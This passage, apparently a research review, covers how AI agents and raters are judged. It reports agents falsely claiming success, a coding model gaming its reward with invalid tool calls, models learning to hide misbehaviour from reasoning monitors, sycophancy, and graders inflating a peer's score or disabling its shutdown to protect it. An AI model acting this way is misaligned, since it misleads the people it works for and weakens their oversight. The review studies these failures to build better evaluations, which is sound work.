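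Invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positives by 27.3 points when the model saw screenshots and by 17.5 points when it received written captions instead, so poor image reading isn't the main cause. An evaluator who judges coding agents therefore shouldn't assume that using text logs avoids the problem.

GPT-5 labelled 500 newly collected runs as successes or failures, and its labels deserve some caution. It had matched a human annotator perfectly on 50 tasks, but the scores of two weaker labellers on those tasks imply that at most four were successes. The match is therefore limited evidence that GPT-5 can recognise a success. The evidence that it can recognise a failure is stronger, because at least 46 of the tasks were failures, and a false positive rate is calculated only from failures.

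A bigger limitation is that the judges are models from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The more robust judges in the study had better visual reasoning, which gives some reason to expect newer models to do better. But the rates could also understate the risk, because the rewriting model made only one attempt per trace and got no feedback on whether it had worked.

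### Defences and their cost

*Gaming the Judge* tested several defences that don't require retraining the judge. The simplest was a warning in the judge's instructions to rely on actions and screenshots and not blindly trust the agent's thoughts. With the warning, invented progress raised false positives by 3 points instead of 7.5 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The increase for GPT-4o was 18 points instead of 27, and for Pixtral-12B it was still 32, down from 36. A checklist of key points that a successful run must satisfy also helped some judges, but less consistently.

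More computation helped mainly against style. When GPT-4o took a majority vote over 32 judgments instead of 4, the effect of a confident tone shrank by about a third, but the effect of invented progress, the more damaging manipulation, shrank by only a tenth. Voting cancels random errors, but a judge that believes a false claim will tend to believe it on every reading. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000 worked better, reducing the effect of invented progress by more than a third.

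The evaluator could also hide the agent's reasoning from the judge, so that the agent can't use it to manipulate the judge. But the judges then recognised fewer real successes, with a drop of about 13 points for o4-mini, and their precision barely improved. Honest reasoning often helps a judge understand why the agent clicked something, and without it, good actions can look pointless.

Across the judges, hiding the reasoning or warning them strongly against it cut reversed verdicts by up to 30–40%, but it also lowered the share of real successes they recognised by 10 to 20 percentage points. For the billing company, that would mean rejecting another 10 to 20 of every 100 correct patches. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that the defences mostly make judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from fake. If so, the defences are worth using where a false pass would do serious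 harm, but they do little for an evaluator who only wants to rank patches.

### Judges that have the log but don't use it

Agents make false claims of success even when nobody rewrites their text. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program checked each run by comparing the final database with the correct one. In 36% of the 1,730 failures, the agent ended by asserting that it had done the job, for example that it had issued a refund when the database showed none. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking.

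Advani then asked five judge models to tell these false successes from real ones. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best result, 0.64, came from removing the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full specification of what the database should contain. The judges had the relevant evidence but mostly didn't use it. These judges, too, are 2024 and 2025 models.

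A simple classifier trained on words and word pairs from past runs scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a human reviewed the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious, the classifier's selection would include 72% of false successes and the best judge's would include 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms, which is tolerable for choosing what to review.

The classifier would be a bad input to a score, though. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style reversed the verdicts of both the classifier and the judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. An agent penalized by such a classifier could presumably learn which phrases it responds to.

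Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, got much better results by telling a judge to check each step. The test used a simulated refund desk with a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility and refund the exact amount. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program then inserted single faults to make 300 bad ones, such as a refund without the eligibility check. Each bad run had a clean original, so Mohammadi could measure

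$$\Delta_J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\hat{y}_J(\tau_k) - \hat{y}_J(\tau_{k,0})\big)$$

where $\hat{y}_J$ is 1 if judge $J$ flags a run, $\tau_k$ is a faulty run and $\tau_{k,0}$ is its clean original.

Subtracting the rate at which a judge flags clean runs can greatly change the results. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply detected none of the faults in the four types that left the reply unchanged. It flagged 34% to 76% of them, but it flagged the clean originals exactly as often. A smaller model told to check every step flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all of the clean ones.

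The 14-billion-parameter judge that checked each step flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, but it did not reliably check the reply itself. In some of the bad runs, the reply included one of four invented promises to the customer. The judge flagged one of these promises every time, but the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. A judge can therefore check every action correctly and still miss a false statement in the agent's reply.

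Advani also told judges to go through each run turn by turn, but this barely helped. The most likely reason for the difference is that the refund desk's procedure states what each step should be and every clean run follows the same script, whereas real agents take many acceptable routes. When Mohammadi wrote a rule that required the tools in a fixed order, it caught every fault of the type it was meant for, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had accepted. The judge flagged none of the clean runs, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, a rate that high would make nearly half of the judge's flags wrong.

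### Scoring the reasoning during training

Now suppose the coding agent is trained on the judge model's marks. It writes in its reasoning that the hidden tests probably use only 2025 and 2026, so it needn't handle leap years, and the judge lowers its mark for this. The agent can earn a higher mark next time by handling leap years or by leaving out the sentence, and leaving it out is easier. The penalty then makes the shortcut harder to detect, but doesn't necessarily make the agent less likely to take it.

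In March 2025, OpenAI reported on a monitor that read an agent's reasoning, actions and outputs while the agent learned to make unit tests pass. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests, including two methods the agent had discovered that worked in nearly all its training environments. According to *Gaming the Judge*, Baker and colleagues found in the same year that models can learn to hide misbehaviour when training rewards them for satisfying such a monitor.

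OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *An Alien Mind* that if training rewards only the outcome of a model's reasoning and never the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. He says that OpenAI has tried to follow this rule since its first reasoning models, and that it hid their reasoning from users partly to protect it from pressure.

The rule has proved hard to follow. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had exposed models' reasoning to automated graders during some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards high-scoring behaviour. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem with a new system that scans training for this mistake, and concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial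 effects.

*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's evidence. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) OpenAI's two main arguments were that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a test of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the models' reasoning gave roughly constant results through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the test results unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

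The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that there could be an effect too small or too narrow for these measurements to detect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of runs anyway, so a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning would not stand out.

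The review describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs and the grader marks down only those, or 1.5 in every 100,000 runs. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which seems to be an error in multiplying 1.5% by 0.1%.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its general monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

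The effect of so little pressure depends on the amount of training. The review uses a rough linear rule: if reasoning accounts for a fraction $f$ of the spread in rewards, then $N$ training runs change the reasoning about as much as $fN$ runs in which it accounts for all of it. The rule follows from a simplified model of training, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it. If it holds, a small weight on the reasoning slows the damage in proportion, but enough training would still do the same damage. Assuming ten trillion tokens of training, a grader that changes its score on 1% of the exposed runs would still affect about 1.5 billion tokens.

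OpenAI had tested this partly by deliberately grading reasoning in experiments. All but one of the experiments graded reasoning in more samples than had been affected in any released model, and the properties OpenAI tracked, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this persuasive for those properties but is less sure about rare ones, which could change at a different speed. Its review also calls OpenAI's post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that the company reports evidence selectively, because some claims rest on unpublished information.

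Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger share of its training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier one had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 runs. An evaluator can't rely on a policy of ignoring the reasoning unless an automatic check enforces it.

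The Indian Express reported that OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 saying that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning (its chain of thought). *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists preventing training on chain of thought among the same guidelines and quotes OpenAI calling full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Because the guidelines state what developers should do, they are not evidence that every grader already complies.

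### Whether to reward the text

An evaluator can give the agent's text no weight, reward only the claims that a log confirms, or use the text in investigations without letting it affect any reward. The best choice may differ between the agent's reasoning and its closing explanation.

An agent controls its explanation much more easily than its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a test of more than 13 models in which researchers gave them instructions such as avoiding a particular word. The models followed such instructions in their final output 37.8% to 69.3% of the time, but most did so in their reasoning less than 10% of the time. This suggests that models can't easily polish their reasoning within a single run, but it doesn't show what happens after many updates that reward polished reasoning. Text labelled "reasoning" can also actually be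 output, like the remarks about progress that the confident agent in the 50-task case study wrote in fields of a structured reply.

Giving the agent's explanation no weight is easy and removes any direct reward for rewording it. In the date example, the combined score would leave out the judge model's mark. But the evaluator loses whatever honest explanations reveal, and some pressure to reword them remains because the requester, the peer agent and the auditor still read them.

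Rewarding confirmed claims keeps some of that information. It could work as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses what the agent must report, such as the program's result for 31 January in five different years, including 2028.
2. The agent gives each result in a fixed form.
3. A program looks for the matching command and output in the system's log, or runs the command again.
4. The score is the number of confirmed reports divided by the number the evaluator asked for.

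The evaluator has to set the list of claims. If the agent chose them, it could fill the report with true but easy ones, all from 2025 and 2026. A program should also do the comparison wherever possible, because the judge models in both Advani's and Mohammadi's tests checked claims badly. An agent whose code gives the wrong date for 2028 gets full marks for the report if it reports that date honestly. The evaluator wants this result because the report exposes the bug, which the test score can then penalize.

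This method can't check every claim. An evaluator can use a log to confirm that the agent ran the program on 29 February, but not that the new rule is easy to maintain. Writing the list also takes work, and an evaluator who forgets leap years in the tests may leave them off the list.

It is best for the evaluator to read the agent's private reasoning without rewarding it. If the agent writes that the tests probably use only two years, the evaluator can add dates from 2028 and rerun every candidate patch. This uses the reasoning to improve the tests without changing the score of the run that contained it. The evaluator must not simply throw out runs in which the agent admits to a shortcut and keep the rest for training, because that favours agents that don't write down their shortcuts.

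This approach depends on the reasoning staying informative, but Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring it is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down. Redwood Research adds that rewarding outputs can change the reasoning indirectly, and that later models may inherit uninformative reasoning from earlier ones whose outputs they learn from. So evaluators also need to measure whether the reasoning still reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now does this during training and before deployment.

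For an agent in training, the most defensible approach is to hide its private reasoning from graders and give its explanation credit only for claims that the log confirms. An evaluator comparing finished agents once has more freedom, because the agents will not learn from the scores. Showing the reasoning to a judge model may then be worthwhile, because it helps the judge recognize good work, provided that the judge has passed an inflation test on similar jobs. Once the evaluator publishes the scores and repeats the comparison, developers can train towards them, and the case for hiding the reasoning applies again.

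## Checking ratings by the people who asked for the work

The billing program's code doesn't determine which date should count as one month after 31 January. This company bills at month-end, so the last day of February is right, but another company might want 1 March. The requester knows which it wanted. It also learns later whether the fix was useful, because it sees whether the bills went out, whether staff had to correct them by hand, and whether the next developer could follow the new rule. Hidden tests cover only the parts of this that somebody thought to write down.

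The maintainers of an open-source project are much like requesters, but they can also read code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who or what had written each one. Most of the patches had passed the hidden tests. After adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the issue at all. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the gap between passing the tests and being accepted may be smaller now.

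To allow for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments, METR also gave them 47 human patches that their projects had already merged. They approved only 68%. Standards may have changed since the merges, and the reviewers lacked their usual automated checks, but a single approval is still weak evidence about a single job. If an agent's true approval rate is 68%, the evaluator needs ratings on about 330 jobs to estimate it to within five percentage points.

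Requesters' opinions depend partly on correctness. *SWE-IF* (2025), which covers 31 language models, found that a score combining correctness with instruction following predicted human preference for code substantially better than either alone. But the billing company, unlike a maintainer, doesn't read code. It can see that the January crash is gone, but not the leap-year fault or how hard the new rule will be to maintain. Its four-star rating therefore combines knowledge with a guess, which the agent's explanation can influence.

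### Training for approval

An early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), measured how far training can push that guess. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people approve of, using two 7-billion-parameter models that are small and old by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs for contest-style problems. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. They earned more money for correct verdicts, and those judging programs could write their own tests and run the code.

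Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points and barely changed correctness. Wen and colleagues also looked at only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. People accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after, a rise of 24.1 points. For wrong programs, acceptance rose 18.3 points, from 29.6% to 47.9%. This is close to an inflation test because the work was wrong both times, although "wrong" covers both near misses and nonsense.

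Neither figure comes from training on preference votes, though people often describe the results that way. The 24.1-point rise followed training on a reward model that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments. A second reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, gave almost the same result (46.7% to 70.2%). For code, there were too few human verdicts to learn from, so the reward was for passing the two easiest unit tests. Passing them correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between judges.

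The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Judges had to rely more on tests they wrote themselves, usually three to five per program, and some wrong programs passed them all. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the incomplete reward caused the problem. A company that tries the patched billing program on this year's dates and sees it work is in much the same position as those judges.

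### Flattery

An agent can also raise its rating by pleasing the requester. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with, flatters or validates its user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a personal conflict in which other people had judged the narrator in the wrong. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated those replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more.

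In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no added instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers right, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, the accuracy-first version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified version.

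The accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, so nobody in this study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so the accurate version may have lost marks for sounding cold. A developer could make its tone warmer without making it less accurate.

There is also a limit to how much flattery can raise ratings. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the unmodified model and either sycophantic one, perhaps because the unmodified model already agreed with people so often. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings of trust and competence rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when praise became excessive. Evaluators should therefore expect training on ratings to produce agreeable agents more than grovelling ones, which are easier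 to spot.

The study closest to the billing company's situation is *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), in which novices debugged machine-learning code with an assistant's help. A highly sycophantic assistant reinforced their misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did badly. Most said they had not noticed the sycophancy, so a rating form that asks whether the agent was too agreeable would probably miss much of it.

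### Persuasion

Argument, like praise, can sway people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On policy questions, the AI systems shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human reply length and speed, their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

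The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

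These experiments measured political attitudes and charitable donations. Nobody rated finished work, so the experiments are indirect evidence about requesters. But participants did rate their conversation partner, and the limits on length and speed lowered their ratings of the partner's arguments by about 12 points out of 100.

To compare these effects, each one can go on a scale from 0 to 1 and then take the requester's weight of 0.2 in the date example:

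| Comparison | Rise in rating, 0 to 1 scale | Adds to combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers after training against before (Wen and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Wrong programs after training against before (Wen and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.037 |
| Satisfaction with the unmodified model against the accurate one (Naveed and Fain) | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Rated strength of arguments without limits on length and speed against with them (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.024 |
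| Rated quality of sycophantic replies against others, live conversations (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.015 |

The tasks differ too much for the exact order to be meaningful, but the sizes matter because four of the five exceed the 0.10 gap between right and wrong patches in the earlier inflation-test example.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a combined score that included users' ratings failed publicly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and how the choice and weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data.

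Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' concerns and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

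That is OpenAI's record of what it did and saw, but its explanation of the cause is much more tentative. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that the thumbs ratings likely amplified the shift and that each of the other changes may have played a part. The explanation is plausible, since adding a new term to a sum leaves the old terms with a smaller share of the total. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions, but it reports no such comparison.

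Later accounts have made OpenAI's explanation sound more certain. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the sentence about the primary reward signal without the words "we believe". It also says that OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction, when the company had said only that it added a signal. The brief is more careful about the remedies, noting that outsiders have had no way to verify them.

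The A/B test looked at thumbs ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the good result was hardly independent evidence. The testers' doubts were more independent, but they were not formal grounds for stopping the release. OpenAI has since said that such doubts can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In a combined score, this would make the testers' judgment a gate, a condition the work must pass before any other signal counts.

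### The requester's own interests

As discussed so far, someone else can mislead an honest requester into giving a wrong rating. Requesters also have their own reasons to give ratings that don't match the work.

One reason a customer might underrate good work is to save money. If the developer refunds any job that gets fewer than three stars, a billing company that is happy with its patch can save the whole fee by giving two. This lowers the developer's score and, if only some developers offer refunds, also changes the ranking. The evaluator can remove the incentive by basing refunds on separate evidence, such as a log showing that the program still crashes.

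Other requesters have reasons to give good ratings. The manager who fills in the form may have chosen the agent, so a bad rating would reflect on her decision. She may also worry that a bad rating will hurt the next contract negotiation if the developer can see who gave it. Confidential ratings help with the worry about negotiation, but not with her interest in defending her decision. To avoid that bias, the evaluator can ask someone who uses the agent and had no part in buying it.

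Some requesters may also use ratings to change how the agent behaves. A company that dislikes clarifying questions could give a one-star rating whenever the agent starts a job by asking any. If the developer trains on these ratings, the agent will ask all customers fewer questions, including those whose requests are ambiguous.

Requesters who want to steer the average also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 19 ratings average 0.60 and the twentieth requester thinks the agent deserves 0.75. An honest rating moves the average to 0.6075, while a rating of 1.0 moves it to 0.62, closer to where she wants it. If the evaluator used the median, ratings of 0.75 and 1.0 would have the same effect if both were above the middle ratings, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating. But the median does not help when a large group of requesters want the same change.

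An evaluator can measure these effects by varying what requesters stand to gain or lose from the ratings they give. For example, it could tell a random half of requesters that their refund doesn't depend on the rating, then compare the average ratings from the two halves on similar jobs.

Another approach is to watch what requesters do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the code editor Cursor train their coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. They track, among other things, whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In an A/B test, edits persisted 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. A requester who removes an edit to fake a bad reaction has to throw away code she could use,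 which is a greater sacrifice than clicking on one star.

But the agent found ways to avoid being scored. The training system at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. Any evaluator who averages only the ratings they receive has the same weakness, and should check whether unrated jobs are worse than the rest.

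Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done and complain when it fails. This is convincing for faults that show up quickly. But their users typically react within an hour of an edit, and the leap-year fault will stay hidden for much longer.

### Rating after use

The obvious remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (2025) bases its case for this on incentives. A person who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, so a chatbot can raise the rating by making that prediction more optimistic. Once she has bought the recommended product and found out whether it meets her needs, the chatbot can no longer gain by manipulating her prediction. This argument holds only to the extent that she can see the outcome by the time she gives the rating.

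Persuasion also wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the same policies again after a median of ten months, and the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect may fade at a different speed for opinions about a patch, but the agent's rhetoric should influence a late rating less. The drawback is fewer ratings, since only about two-thirds of the study's participants came back. Late ratings also reflect other people's mistakes, because a company may blame the patch for a fault that another developer introduced in the meantime.

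Someone choosing an agent in 2026 can't wait until 2028 to see how its work turns out, so *RLHS* proposes simulating the outcome before asking for the rating. The evaluator could do this fairly easily for the billing program by running a copy with the clock set forward one month at a time to the end of 2030, and showing the company the date on every bill. Someone at the company might then notice a bill dated 28 February 2028, even if nobody had thought of leap years in advance. The simulation could not show how hard the code will be to maintain.

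### Hiding the explanation

The evaluator can also withhold the agent's explanation from the requester until she has rated the work. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time if it gave an explanation, less often than if it gave none.

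People are also bad at judging which explanations help them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds, including the model's reasoning trace and a separate argument for the answer written afterwards. Participants found the argument helpful 83% of the time and the trace 56.5% of the time. But they became worse at catching wrong answers the more an explanation convinced them that an answer was right.

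As with judge models, hiding the explanation also removes any honest help it gives, so a compromise is to collect two ratings. The company first tries the patched program on its own examples and rates it, then reads the agent's explanation and rates it again. Only the first rating enters the combined score. For jobs that later turn out to be wrong, the evaluator compares the two ratings to see how much the explanation raised the company's rating.

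### A common format

When requesters compare the work of several agents, the evaluator can present it all in the same format, with the same headings, the same maximum length and no names. The best support for this comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that an AI held to human length and speed was no more persuasive than a coached debater. They limited length and speed together, so it isn't clear how much a length limit would do alone.

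Hiding who or what produced the work gives raters limited protection against misleading work. METR sensibly hid the source so that maintainers would judge the patch rather than its author, but it did not compare these reviews with reviews by people who knew the source. Wen and colleagues also hid which model had produced each output, yet their judges accepted far more wrong work from the model after it was trained. The misleading part was in the program or argument, so changing the label or layout would not have removed it.

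### Asking for checkable facts

The evaluator can replace questions about satisfaction with questions that have a factual answer. The billing company could report:

- the date on each bill it has sent since the fix;
- whether anyone has had to edit the new code;
- how many staff hours went on corrections.

Requesters can still answer differently because they are in a bad mood, find the agent charming or hope for a refund, but the evaluator can check their answers against the billing log and the code history.

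Giving readers something to check can help them judge whether a statement is true. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that made statements about a dataset. Some people saw citations to the data behind each statement, others saw the code that produced it, and others saw neither. For incorrect statements, perceived accuracy averaged −2.17 with citations, 0.03 with code and 1.63 with neither. For accurate statements, both citations and code raised perceived accuracy. Citations therefore helped people tell true statements from false ones, whereas the explanations in the earlier studies had mostly made everything more believable. Citations probably helped because readers can compare them with the data, while they can only judge whether an argument is convincing.

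Even so, the facts have to include the ones that would reveal a fault. Wen and colleagues found that their trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and that judges had trouble catching the selective quotations even when they checked them against the passage. A company that reports only this year's bill dates will answer accurately and still miss the leap-year fault. Of the four remedies, this one seems the most useful for a coding job, especially when combined with the simulated bills.

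### Is satisfaction the goal?

A developer might object by asking what grounds an evaluator has to overrule a company that paid for the work and is happy with it.

The objection is right for some qualities. If the company prefers short explanations or a friendlier tone, there is no further fact about which is better. A second study by Naveed and Fain also gives the objection some support. In it, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version had helped, and if the results are the same, the more pleasant assistant is better.

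But satisfaction depends on when somebody asks and what the requester knows at the time. The company is happy with the patch today and will be unhappy in February 2028. An evaluator who counts the later reaction isn't overruling the company's preferences, because that reaction is also the company's own and rests on more information. People also seem to want this when they think about it in general. A survey that Naveed and Fain cite found that people in several countries named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI.

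The work also affects people who didn't request it. The company's customers will receive their bills a day early, but they never see the rating form. In the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, the other party didn't get to rate the chatbot's advice.

The evaluator can respect the requester's preferences by asking her separately whether she liked working with the agent and whether the program now does what she needed. Her answer to the first question is final, but her answer to the second is partly a factual claim about the program, which she can get wrong and the evaluator can check.

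## Checking ratings by other AI agents

In the date example, another AI agent rates the patch 0.7 out of 1. A peer agent can be a useful critic because it can read the new rule and may notice the leap-year fault.

When peers praise the faulty patch instead, there are three likely causes, and the ratings look the same in each case. The agents may be colluding, having agreed to rate each other highly. A peer may favour the agent without any agreement, because of who did the work or what a low rating would lead to. Or the peers may share a blind spot and all honestly miss the leap year, as copies of one model probably would.

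The evaluator can tell them apart by keeping the patch the same and changing something else:

| Cause | What changes the rating of an identical patch | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Whether the rater can recognise an ally's work and expect something in return | Random choice of raters, hidden authorship, no private messages |
| Favour without agreement | What the rater knows about the author and about the consequences of a low rating | Hiding the author, their shared history and the consequences |
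| Shared blind spot | Using a different kind of model as the rater | Raters that make different mistakes |

Hiding the author's name should lower ratings inflated by either collusion or favouritism, so to tell the two apart, the evaluator also has to vary whether the agents can communicate. Communication isn't easy to control, since agents can build their own channel, as OpenAI's agents did with a message board in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. Even when names are hidden, colluders may recognise each other's work by its style or by a comment they agreed to leave in the code.

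### Raising a score to prevent a shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues asked models to grade a peer agent that would be shut down if its grade was too low. In the main grading task, the model worked for a fictional company, scored 20 of the peer's answers in a spreadsheet and reported the average. The company's written policy was to shut down any agent whose average fell below a threshold. The threshold was 80% for a set of maths, factual and science questions. Two other sets, one of word associations scored for creativity and one of stand-in "harmful" outputs about the colour red, were each tested with thresholds of 80 and 90. The peer's true performance was always below the threshold. In a related task, the model graded the peer's finances from A to C. The accounts showed losses that deserved a C, which meant shutdown.

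Nobody told the models to protect the peer. They learned about it from a memory file summarising 47 rounds of trust games, which gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In the control condition, the company's policy didn't mention shutdown. Potter and colleagues measured

$$\Delta = \frac{k_1}{n_1} - \frac{k_0}{n_0}$$

where $k_1$ is the number of runs, out of $n_1$ with the shutdown rule, in which the model inflated the score past the threshold, and $k_0$ and $n_0$ are the same counts without the rule. The subtraction removes ordinary leniency. If a model lifted the peer over the threshold in 40 of 100 runs with the rule and 10 of 100 without it, the effect would be 30 points. But this measure ignores any inflation that stops short of the threshold. Reporting a true 50 as a 75 counts as nothing, although it would matter a great deal in a combined score.

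The study covered two models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). All eight protected peers in some way, including peers they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative peers more. The study's headline rate of "up to 99%" covers several behaviours besides inflating scores. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, links a figure of 99.7% to Gemini 3 Flash disabling a peer's shutdown mechanism, so that figure does not measure how often models inflate ratings.

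Kahn also reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would bring the peer above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown and called them unethical. An open refusal is better than a false score, but it can still inflate the result. If the evaluator fills in a refused rating with the past average of 0.7, an agent that deserved 0.2 is overrated by half the scale. It's safer to send the job to another rater.

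### Is the effect real outside the experiment?

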